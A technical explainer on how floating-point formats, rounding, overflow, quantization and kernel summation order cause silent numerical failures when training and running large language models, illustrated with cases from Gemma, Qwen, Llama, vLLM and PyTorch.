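# Silent Numerical Failures in Training and Running Large Language Models

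## Number formats, rounding and silent failure

A large language model generates text by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, each of which a computer stores with a limited number of digits. Ordinary scientific software uses 64 or 32 bits per number. People who train and run language models mostly use 16, often 8 and lately 4, because shorter numbers take less memory and move through a chip faster. Shorter formats also increase rounding error, and occasionally a value does not fit the format at all. These errors usually do no visible harm, but when they do, the program usually keeps running and producing text.

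A *silent numerical failure* is an error in a model's arithmetic that changes what the model learns or outputs without causing a crash or error message. How such an error starts depends on what the numbers are used for, so we first follow a single token through a model.

### One token through a model

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for Alibaba's open Qwen models, defines a causal language model as one that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Such a model writes one token at a time.

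Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The model looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for the last token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by large tables of numbers and adds the result to the vector. The numbers in the tables are the *weights*, which are set in training and stay the same for every text. The numbers the model computes along the way are the *activations*, which differ for every text.

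*Attention* passes information from one token to another. The layer computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token so far. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The layer then adds up the value vectors, each weighted by its token's probability. Between such steps, *normalization* rescales a vector to a standard size so that activations do not grow from layer to layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries.

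After the last layer, one more multiplication yields a raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or always takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding* or temperature 0. It appends the chosen token and repeats the process. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software keeps them in memory, in the *KV cache*, and reads them again at every step. For texts of 128,000 tokens or more, this cache often takes up most of the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), according to *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, a study of a widely used open-source program for running models.

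An error anywhere along this route can reach the output. A bad activation feeds into every later layer, a wrongly chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues, and the model reads a damaged cache entry again at each later step. Training uses the same computation and adds a backward pass, which computes a *gradient* for each weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the prediction. Many gradients are tiny, which makes them hard to represent in a short format.

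### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Chips store most of these numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign. A few bits hold the exponent, which sets the power of two, and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits themselves. If S is the sign bit, E the stored exponent, M the stored mantissa and m the number of mantissa bits, an ordinary value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

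The bias is a constant that lets the exponent go below zero. In the 8-bit format E4M3 (four exponent bits, three mantissa bits), the bias is 7. The bit pattern 0 1001 101 has E = 9 and M = 5, so its value is 2² × 1.625 = 6.5. The next larger value E4M3 can represent is 7, so 6.7 rounds to 6.5.

A floating-point format's exponent bits determine its *range*, which is how large or small a number it can hold, and its mantissa bits determine its *precision*, which is how finely it separates nearby numbers.

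| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.0156 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 1.25 |

A normal value keeps all its mantissa bits. Below the smallest normal value, each format has a few *subnormal* numbers with fewer significant digits, and below those there is only zero.

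BF16 is the upper half of an FP32 number, so it has the same range but far fewer digits. FP16 has eight times the precision of BF16 but a much narrower range. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), BF16 still became the usual training format because its range made loss scaling unnecessary. Loss scaling multiplies the training loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. For FP8, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. Developers now often publish a model in more than one format. For example, SemiAnalysis, which tracks AI hardware, lists the open model GLM-5.1 in BF16 and in an FP8 edition that is cheaper to run.

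The gap between two neighbouring numbers in a format is the *rounding step*. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build neural networks, calls the step just above 1 `eps`. The step doubles at every power of two. In E4M3, it is 0.125 just above 1, 0.5 between 4 and 8, and 32 between 256 and 448. The rounding error stays roughly constant relative to the number. Rounding a normal value shifts it by at most about 0.05% in FP16, 0.4% in BF16 and 6% in E4M3.

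A value too large for its format *overflows*. In FP16 or BF16 it becomes infinity, and a later step such as infinity minus infinity produces NaN ("not a number"). For 8-bit formats, the *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), a standard written by engineers from AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA, requires two modes of conversion. The saturating mode replaces a value that is too large with the largest one the format has. The other mode turns it into infinity in E5M2 and into NaN in E4M3, which has no infinity. The standard does not require a chip to raise a flag in either mode, so a chip can follow it without reporting the overflow. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalogue of 109 number formats, gives the example of converting 1000 to E4M3, which produces 448 under the convention of AMD's chips and NaN under that of Google's TPU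 chips. Both chips can correctly claim to support E4M3, so a model moved from one to the other can give different results with no warning.

Values too small for a format *underflow* to zero. Attention probabilities never exceed 1, so they sit in the lower part of the E4M3 range. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of fast attention on AMD processors, reports that without scaling, a probability below 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) loses digits and one below 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) becomes zero. If a token spread its attention evenly over 2,000 earlier tokens, each probability would be 0.0005 and would round to zero.

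### Why the order of addition matters

In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in Python, where (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0 but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Python's 64-bit floating-point numbers are more than 16,000 apart near 1e20, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged.

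Rounding can also discard a small number added to a larger one at everyday sizes, if the format keeps few digits. With three decimal digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, needs five. In BF16, neighboring values just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a running total that starts at 0 and adds 1 a thousand times stops at 256. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

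These rounding differences are deterministic. When Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, every run gave the same bits. The *kernel*, the low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip, sets the order in which numbers are added, and that order can vary. A kernel may split a long sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards, and a different split can change the last digits. In a language model, normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all add up long lists in this way.

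Designers of chips and software limit the damage with *mixed precision*, doing most of the arithmetic in a short format and keeping the sensitive parts in a longer one. As Micikevicius and colleagues described in 2022, a chip multiplies FP8 inputs but delivers the sum of the products in a wider format, typically FP32. This protection can fail. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, Kübler and colleagues traced a fault to sums that were officially FP32 but lost precision during accumulation once they reached about 100,000 terms, a length that attention over a very long text requires. When a model had to find one planted fact in 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 91% with BF16 but 13% with FP8, and nothing crashed. After the engineers changed the kernel to move its partial sums regularly into a true FP32 register, FP8 reached 89%, so nearly all of the loss had come from the summation rather than the 8-bit storage.

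### Many numbers, one scale

A 4-bit format has at most 16 different values, too few to represent weights of all sizes directly. *Quantization* therefore uses a shared scale for each group of weights. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest available level, and stores only that level. To use the weight, it multiplies the level by the scale.

If the weights 0.02, −0.03, 0.05 and 1.4 are quantized to signed 4-bit levels from −7 to 7, the scale must be 1.4 / 7 = 0.2 for the largest weight to fit. Without the 1.4, the scale would be 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007.

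| Weight | Level at scale 0.2 | Restored value | Level at scale 0.007 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.021 |
| −0.03 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 1.4 | (absent) | (absent) |

One large neighbour wipes out the other three weights. The model still loads and runs, with zeros where it had small numbers.

A 4-bit floating-point format spaces its levels unevenly, which helps only a little. As defined in ONNX, an open format for exchanging models between programs, it can hold 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Fitting 1.4 to the top level gives a scale of about 0.23, so 0.05 becomes 0.21 and still rounds to 0. Sharing each scale among fewer numbers helps more, because any one large weight then affects fewer small ones. According to Vasilev, the industry's standard 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses one scale for every 32 numbers,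 while NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses one for every 16. Operators already run large models in NVFP4. For example, vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a team from the company DaoCloud serving the model GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs. Most makers of 4-bit model files also use calibration, which means running sample text through the model to decide which rounding errors matter most.

Activations have scales too, and the largest activation depends on the input text. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (viplismism, 2026), a personal blog post, describes an optional vLLM setting that computed the KV cache's scale from the first request and never updated it. If the largest key in that request is 5, the scale is 0.025 and the largest key the cache can hold is 448 × 0.025 = 11.2. The cache then stores a key of 20 from a later request as 11.2.

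### Sources and visible forms

Software testers distinguish crash bugs from silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines silent bugs as those that cause incorrect behaviour without a crash or error. It explains that they are hard to catch because recognizing a wrong output requires knowing the correct one, whereas a crash looks much the same everywhere. The paper's testing tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. Of these, 74% had been there for more than three years, and 96% would not have been found by comparing CPU and GPU results. Its category of silent bugs includes slowdowns and misleading messages, which are not numerical failures. A silent numerical failure can occur without a bug, as in the example of the four weights, where every step is correct.

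Such failures have five sources, and it pays to keep them apart because each needs a different remedy.

- **Range:** a value overflows or underflows. More exponent bits or a better scale will help.
- **Precision:** the value fits, but digits that matter do not. This takes more mantissa bits, so a switch from FP16 to BF16 can cure a range problem and create a precision problem.
- **Order of operations:** two kernels add the same numbers differently. Both results are legitimate, and the trouble starts when something relies on their being equal.
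- **Faulty hardware:** a chip computes a wrong result and gives no error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes many cases in large systems to defects in individual devices that show only at certain loads or temperatures. The same calculation on a healthy chip comes out right.
- **Coarse weights:** compression to a few levels has removed something the model needed, and no care in the later arithmetic brings it back.

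The output seldom shows which of these is the cause. The most obvious symptom is NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single bad key makes the softmax total NaN for every token that attends to it, and soon all the logits are NaN. viplismism uses this to explain why a Qwen vision-language model printed only exclamation marks. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a search for the highest logit stays on the first entry in the vocabulary, which in Qwen's case is "!". That part of the explanation is sound, but the account of where the first NaN came from is less convincing. viplismism derives it from the clipped cache values through a normalization formula that subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and RMSNorm contains no such subtraction.

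The same fault can raise an error or silently corrupt the output, depending on the settings. On a Qwen model's discussion page, the user als-991011 reported an error about infinite or NaN probabilities when running the model in FP16 (*when i use torch.float16,i face this problem*). Another user got no error, only stray exclamation marks. Switching to a different attention kernel solved the problem for both.

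A model can also repeat tokens without any NaN, when rounding shifts the probabilities enough to cause a loop. Another silent failure is incoherent text, which a speed test doesn't detect. In *FP8 series models hosting with the official 2509 vLLM*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes two FP8 models that completed vLLM's benchmark but returned garbled text, while the full-precision versions wrote normally. Slightly worse answers are much harder to notice. Using validated software, Kübler and colleagues measured a loss of one or two percentage points on reasoning tests when they moved one model's attention and KV cache to FP8. Reading individual answers would not reveal a difference of that size.

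Numerical errors in training can make a run learn more slowly, stall or collapse. There may be no odd text to point to the cause, so people can easily blame the data or the learning rate. Qi and colleagues blame BF16 rounding for much of the instability in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Before training anything, they compared the probabilities that the sampling software and the training software computed from the same weights. The two agreed much more closely in FP16 than in BF16, and training in FP16 was also more stable.

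## Overflow, underflow and lost digits in 16-bit arithmetic

Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 tends to fail because its range is too narrow, whereas BF16 tends to lose digits, even in numbers of ordinary size. Engineers trained with FP16 first, and gradients were the first values to fall outside its range.

### Gradients too small for FP16

A gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero in FP16 because it is less than half the smallest positive FP16 number, the subnormal 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). The corresponding weight is not updated, and training continues. This can happen to every gradient in a layer, as it did in the first layer of a network in a worked example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

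The standard remedy comes from *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), by engineers at Baidu and NVIDIA. They kept weights, activations and gradients in FP16, but stored a second copy of the weights in FP32, the *master weights*, and applied every update to that copy. They also added up long sums in FP32 and multiplied the loss by a large number S before the backward pass, a technique called loss scaling.

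Loss scaling relies on the chain rule. Multiplying the loss by S multiplies every gradient by S, and dividing the gradients by S afterwards in FP32 restores their true size. With S = 32,768, the gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which FP16 stores at full precision. Dividing by S then recovers 1 × 10⁻⁸ to within 0.05%.

If S is too small, some gradients still round to zero. If it is too large, the biggest gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. Narang and colleagues set S by hand, at values from 8 to about 32,000. Current software adjusts S during the run, a method called *dynamic loss scaling*. One training step then goes as follows.

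1. Convert the master weights to FP16, run the model forward and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the loss by S.
3. Run the backward pass in FP16, which yields gradients S times their true size.
4. Divide the gradients by S in FP32 and check them for infinity and NaN.
5. If any turn up, throw the gradients away, leave the weights as they are and lower S.
6. Otherwise update the master weights, and after a long run of clean steps raise S.

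PyTorch's GradScaler starts with the loss scale S at 65,536, halves it after an overflow and doubles it after 2,000 consecutive steps without one. It skips any step whose gradients overflow, which loses one batch of data but prevents an infinite gradient from permanently corrupting the weights.

Networks differ widely in how much they need loss scaling. Narang and colleagues trained the same networks in FP32 and FP16, and six image classifiers needed no scaling. The Multibox SSD object detector diverged without it, but with S = 8 it scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in FP32. A factor of 8 saves only gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ from underflow, so whether the detector trained depended on gradients in that range. An English-to-French translation network trained without scaling but came out slightly worse. FP32 runs of that network with identical settings also differed noticeably from one another,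 so someone with a single FP16 run could not easily have detected the drop in quality.

### Failures inside the safeguards

Dynamic scaling halves S after every overflow, even when S did not cause it. For example, if an activation overflows in the forward pass, the gradients contain NaN whatever S is. If this happens in every thousandth batch, S never gets the 2,000 clean steps it needs to rise, so it can only fall. After 15 skipped steps, about 15,000 steps into the run, S has dropped from 65,536 to 2, and the gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero again.

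The value of S is a much better indicator of this problem than the number of skipped steps, which would look normal. According to the PyTorch documentation, users should expect skips in the first few steps and then one every few hundred or thousand steps, and the run above stays within that range. The remedy is to log S, stop the run if it falls below a set minimum, and then find the layer that overflows and compute it in FP32.

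The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight updates, has a weak spot of its own. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which changes each weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and its usual value is 10⁻⁸. In FP16 that constant is itself zero. The squares vanish too, because any gradient below about 0.00017 has a square too small for FP16. Such a weight gets an update of m / 0, which is infinity, and a weight with no gradient at all gets 0 / 0, which is NaN.

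A larger ε such as 10⁻⁶ fits in FP16 and prevents the division by zero, but the update is still wrong. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴, the stored v remains zero, so the optimizer takes a step of 100η instead of η. Keeping m, v and ε in FP32 alongside the master weights fixes both problems. People who convert a whole model to FP16 with one command and then train it directly lose this protection.

### Activations above 65,504

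Loss scaling does not prevent overflow in the forward pass, where large activations can exceed the FP16 limit of 65,504. Google's open Gemma models are the best-documented current case. *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (Daniel and Michael, 2025) reports that activations exceed this limit in every Gemma 3 model from 1 to 27 billion weights. Daniel and Michael run Unsloth, which makes software for adapting models to new data. The problem affects older NVIDIA cards such as the T4, the V100 and the RTX 20 series, whose fast matrix units handle FP16 but not BF16. Their remedy keeps intermediate activations in BF16, does only the matrix multiplications in FP16, and runs everything else, including normalization, in FP32. Using FP32 throughout would also work, but they say it sometimes makes matrix multiplications 4 to 10 times slower.

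Gemma 4 has the same weakness. In the bug report *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability*, danielhanchen (2026) ran reinforcement learning on the two smallest Gemma 4 models in FP16. Step 1 looked normal, with a gradient size of 0.11 and a reward of 1.4, but the program crashed at step 2 because the token-sampling code received NaN probabilities. The damage had already occurred in step 1. The model's first layer multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry. FP16 can represent two entries of 300, but their product, 90,000, overflows to infinity.

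The repair computes that product in FP32 and caps it at 65,280, the largest number that both FP16 and BF16 can hold, before converting it back. The FP16 maximum of 65,504 would not work as the cap because it rounds up to 65,536 in BF16, which becomes infinity again on the next conversion to FP16. Over 100 training steps, the repaired FP16 run took 0.3% longer than a BF16 run and earned a mean reward of 1.14, compared with 1.21 for BF16. One run of each is too little to show whether the cap does any harm, but the experiment does show that a model's activations need checking before anyone follows the advice of Qi and colleagues to use FP16 for reinforcement learning.

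An automated reviewer also pointed out that the repair might never take effect, because Unsloth's loader installs a replacement function only if its declaration matches the original and otherwise skips it without an error. The declaration in the first versions of the patch did not match, and danielhanchen later removed the mismatched annotation.

In the larger Gemma 4 models, the overflow occurs in the part that reads images and does not crash the program. In *Fix vision fp16 overflow*, wenqiangire-commits reported that a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 running under vLLM answered a request to describe an image with 50 padding tokens, the filler normally used to even out text lengths. vLLM logged no warning. wenqiangire-commits attributed the failure to a normalization step that subtracts constants as large as 54,000. Subtracting 54,000 from an activation of −20,000 gives −74,000, which FP16 stores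 as minus infinity, and the next operations turn that into NaN.

*Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) reports the same fault in Hugging Face's transformers library, but places the overflow one operation earlier, where the model multiplies the image activations by a constant. Either way, the large number is temporary, because the normalization reduces it immediately afterwards. Bluear7878 also measured the fault's effect on a test score, using 200 multiple-choice questions about images.

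| Format | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 42.0% | 91.0% |
| BF16 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

All 200 FP16 answers produced without the fix came from NaN logits. The 42% score reflects only how the scoring program handled NaN, but anyone who saw just that number would think the model was weak. The fix does the multiplication and the normalization in FP32. wenqiangire-commits instead kept the whole image part in BF16, or in FP32 on chips without BF16. Both fixes cover both suspected operations, so the disagreement over which one overflows first makes no practical difference.

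NaN in FP16 need not start with a large number. In *int8_weight_only via quantize_() API on torch.float16 models results in NaN values*, vmpuri (2025) reported to the developers of torchao, PyTorch's quantization library, that Llama 3.1 printed only exclamation marks when its weights were compressed to 8-bit integers and its other arithmetic was in FP16. The Qwen model above showed the same symptom of NaN logits. Llama's output was normal when the starting weights were in BF16. A second user confirmed both results.

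The fault appeared on a Mac's GPU and CPU and on an x86 CPU, so a single bad kernel is unlikely to be the cause. Just before the first NaN, vmpuri saw some intermediate values come very close to zero. That suggests underflow, perhaps a divisor that rounded to zero, but neither user traced the fault to a line of code. The workaround was to load the model in BF16 before quantizing it.

vLLM avoids this problem in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 by refusing to run them in FP16. In the forum thread *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM*, a user trying to run Gemma 3 on an AMD card got an error that the model type "does not support float16" because of numerical instability. The user had already got an error for BF16, which vLLM does not accept for GGUF, the file format of that compressed model. The user gave up, although both messages listed FP32 as allowed. In *Auto-select compatible dtype for GGUF models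 on Blackwell*, kitaekatt proposed that vLLM choose FP32 automatically when the two rules conflict on NVIDIA's newest chips. An explicit error like this is inconvenient, but it is easier to deal with than output full of padding tokens.

### Updates too small for BF16

Qi and colleagues explain that loss scaling adds overhead to large distributed runs, because all the machines must synchronize before each update to check for overflow and agree on S. BF16 made this synchronization unnecessary, but it rounds more coarsely. The table gives the rounding step at four sizes of number that occur in language models.

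| Near the value | Example | BF16 step | FP16 step | FP32 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | a weight | 0.00012 | 0.000015 | 0.000000002 |
| 20 | a high logit | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |
| 4,100 | a token's position | 32 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 54,000 | a constant in Gemma 4's image part | 256 | 32 | 0.004 |

The last row shows that coarse rounding can be harmless. BF16 rounds Gemma 4's large image activations to multiples of 256, but computing that part in FP32 did not change the BF16 score of 91.5%.

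Training is more sensitive to rounding, because each step changes a weight only slightly. If a BF16 weight of 0.02 receives an update of 0.00001, the sum rounds back to 0.02, because the next representable value is about 0.00012 away. Each later update of that size is lost in the same way, so a thousand updates that should raise the weight by half leave it unchanged.

An FP32 master copy of the weights accumulates the updates. If a weight starts at 0.02, its BF16 copy, which the model computes with, stays the same for eight updates and rises to the next BF16 value at the ninth. Loss scaling does not keep small updates from being rounded away, because the software divides the gradients by the scale factor S before the update.

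FP16 also loses updates. Narang and colleagues calculated that an update can disappear once the weight is about 2,048 times as large. The same reasoning gives a ratio of 256 for BF16. In their experiments, a Mandarin speech recognizer matched the FP32 baseline when they updated an FP32 copy of the weights, but lost 80% of its accuracy relative to that baseline when they updated the FP16 weights directly. Some of those updates were too small for FP16 to represent, and others disappeared when added to the weights.

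An Adam update is usually about the size of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, updates of this size leave BF16 weights larger than about 0.004 unchanged, and they move weights between 0.002 and 0.004 by 0.000015, 50% more than they should. The model keeps learning through its smaller weights only, so the loss may well fall for a while. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises keeping FP32 master weights for long runs, small learning rates and all reinforcement learning, and accepts BF16 alone for short fine-tuning with a large learning rate. The extra copy increases total memory use less than it might seem, because activations take up most of the memory in training.

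### Positions that collide

Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens, so most current models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE). The software splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a frequency fixed for that pair. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, which is proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

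Positions stored in BF16 start to collide just above 256. From 4,096 to 8,192 the available values are 32 apart, so positions 4097 to 4111 all become 4096. Those fifteen tokens then get identical rotations, and the angles no longer indicate their order. A test prompt of 200 tokens would not reveal the problem. FP16 would not fix it, since its values are 4 apart in the same range.

In 2024 Unsloth found that Hugging Face's code for Llama and Gemma, when run in BF16, rounded positions 8189, 8190 and 8191 all to 8192. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) describes the same mistake in the Keras library and notes that Google DeepMind's own code stores positions as integers. Hugging Face moved the position calculation to FP32 in version 4.38.2 of transformers.

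Programmers can easily undo this remedy by accident. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* (2025) has a setting, autocast, that chooses a format for each operation and runs matrix multiplications in a 16-bit one. If a programmer converts positions to FP32 and then multiplies them by the frequencies inside autocast, the multiplication still runs in BF16. The same collision recurred this way in image-generation software in 2026. The code has to switch autocast off for that multiplication.

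Even with exact positions, RoPE in BF16 departs from its intended property that only the distance between tokens matters, as Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *When Precision Meets Position*. The error grows with the length of the text, and they attribute a significant part of it to the first token. A plausible cause is that rounding after the rotation depends on the absolute angle, so two pairs of tokens at the same distance can get slightly different scores. This effect is much smaller than that of a collision and matters mainly to people training models on very long texts.

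Two programs can also compute different results from the same model because only one of them rounds a constant. Gemma multiplies each token's embedding by the square root of the embedding dimension. For a dimension of 3,072, that is 55.4256, which becomes 55.5 in BF16. Daniel and Michael listed this among the precision problems they found, but Google's code does this rounding. If Google trained the model with that code in BF16, the weights adapted to 55.5, and a program that uses the exact root departs from the original.

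### Logits that tie

Near 20, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if the two best tokens have logits of 20.00 and 20.05, both round to 20.00. Greedy decoding should pick the second token, but the choice now depends on the tie-breaking rule, often vocabulary order. Random sampling is affected less, because rounding only changes the relative probabilities of these two tokens from 49% and 51% to 50% each. FP16 would keep the logits distinct, at 20.00 and 20.047. Top-k sampling can also drop the wrong token when rounded logits tie at the cutoff.

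Rounding the final scores (logits) can make two of them equal but cannot reverse their order. The remedy is to do the last multiplication, which produces the logits, in FP32 and keep the result in that format. Converting BF16 logits to FP32 afterwards does not help, because rounding has already discarded the digits that distinguished them.

The lost digits probably matter little for most single answers. Qi and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek model on competition mathematics in all three formats, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. It scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32 on AMC problems, and 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on the harder AIME problems. FP32 is the most precise format but came last on AIME, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise. When two tokens tie, either is usually an equally good continuation.

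### Softmax collapse

The training loss depends on the same logits, and there a lost digit can remove part of the gradient. Let t be the correct token. Its margin m is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the other logits z. The loss and the gradient on the correct token's logit are

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

gradient = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) − 1

As the model grows more certain, the margin m rises and e^(−m) shrinks. Eventually 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient on the correct token are both exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this *softmax collapse* in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

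*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the threshold as a margin of 5.5 in BF16, 16.6 in FP32 and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers. The same arithmetic gives 7.6 for FP16. A margin of 5.5 means a probability of 99.6% for the correct token, which language models routinely reach on predictable text such as the second half of a long word. This is a strong reason to compute the loss in FP32, where the model has to be much closer to certain before the loss rounds to zero.

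The gradients on the wrong tokens do not become zero at the same point, because their formula never adds a tiny number to 1. Barron and colleagues give the example of three logits, 9, −9 and −9, with the first correct. In FP32 the standard functions return a loss of 0 and a gradient of 0 on the correct logit, while each wrong logit still gets a gradient of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The three gradients should sum to zero, but they sum to about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

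Prieto and colleagues studied how this affects *grokking*, where a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Their main task was addition modulo 113, and they trained without the usual weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Progress on new examples stopped when softmax collapse began, earlier in FP32 than in 64-bit arithmetic and earlier still in FP16. To test whether the missing gradient was the cause, they set the correct answer's gradient to zero by hand, and learning stopped in much the same way.

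They also explain that the logits grow so large because a network that gets every training example right can lower the loss further just by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Their remedy, *StableMax*, replaces e^x in the softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for positive x and 1 / (1 − x) for negative x, so it grows linearly instead of exponentially. With StableMax, networks that had only memorized the training data learned the rule without weight decay. However, StableMax gives different probabilities from softmax, so it changes the loss as well as the arithmetic.

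Barron and colleagues compute the ordinary softmax differently. They sum e^(z − z_t) over every token except the correct one and pass the result to log1p, a standard function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. The gradient on the correct token is then minus the sum of the other gradients, so the gradients sum to zero by construction.

They attribute the damage to how Adam scales its updates. When every example in a batch is past the threshold, the gradients nearly vanish and v, the running average of squared gradients, decays towards zero. Then weight decay, or the leftover gradients on the wrong answers, pulls a few examples back under the threshold, and their gradient returns all at once. Adam divides it by the square root of v, which is now tiny, so it takes a huge step and the loss jumps. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, accuracy on new examples had reached 61%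 when such a jump cut it to 23%. With the repaired loss, it rose smoothly to 85%.

The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ makes these jumps more likely. With weight decay, the margin stops growing at about log(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just past the FP32 threshold of 16.6. With ε at 10⁻⁷ the margin stops at 16.1, and the standard loss settles without jumps. Raising ε is therefore an easy remedy for anyone who cannot change the loss function.

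The clearest evidence for these jumps comes from small networks that memorize all their training data, and a language model in pretraining seldom gets near that state. Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer, as does distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Barron and colleagues found a related error in distillation. The standard code rounds both sets of probabilities before subtracting them, so when the two models nearly agree, the difference is mostly rounding error. In their FP32 example, three logits differed from the teacher's by at most 10⁻⁷, but one gradient was only slightly more than a third of its correct value and another had the wrong sign. Even a student that matches its teacher exactly gets a small gradient that pushes it away. Their fix subtracts the logits first and computes the difference in probability from that, which gives a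 gradient of exactly zero when the two models agree.

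## Training in eight and four bits

Training below 16 bits extends mixed precision. Developers round the inputs to the matrix multiplications in the linear layers, which account for most of the computation, and keep nearly everything else in BF16 or FP32. Each linear layer needs three multiplications. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights, and the backward pass uses one multiplication to compute gradients for the activations and another for the weights. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) keeps embeddings, normalization and the softmax in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights, Adam's running averages and the accumulated gradients in FP32.

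### Blocks that share a scale

*Microscaling* formats, such as MXFP4 and NVFP4, share a scale within small blocks of numbers. MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ in block size and in how they store the scale. In MXFP4 and its 8-bit relative MXFP8, the scale must be a power of two, whereas NVFP4 stores it in E4M3 and adds one FP32 scale for the whole tensor.

The finer scale keeps more of the 4-bit levels in use. Suppose the largest value in an MXFP4 block is slightly above 3. A scale slightly above 0.5 would place it on 6, the top level, but MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so the software rounds the scale up to 1. It then stores the value as 3 and never uses the levels 4 and 6 in that block. NVIDIA avoids rounding the scale down because that would clip large values, and clipping has hurt convergence in 8-bit training. Smaller blocks also help, but *Is Finer Better?* reports that a quantized model's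 output gets worse once blocks shrink below a certain size.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit inputs four to six times as fast as BF16 inputs, but whole training runs speed up much less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) puts the gain over BF16 at about 20%.

### How gradients pass through the rounding

A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the slope of the rounding function is zero and the chain rule would give every weight a gradient of zero. Training software therefore ignores the rounding in the backward pass. It computes the gradient as if the rounded weight were the true one, adds the update to the FP32 master weight, and rounds the result again at the next step. The gradient is approximate, and errors in the same direction at every step accumulate.

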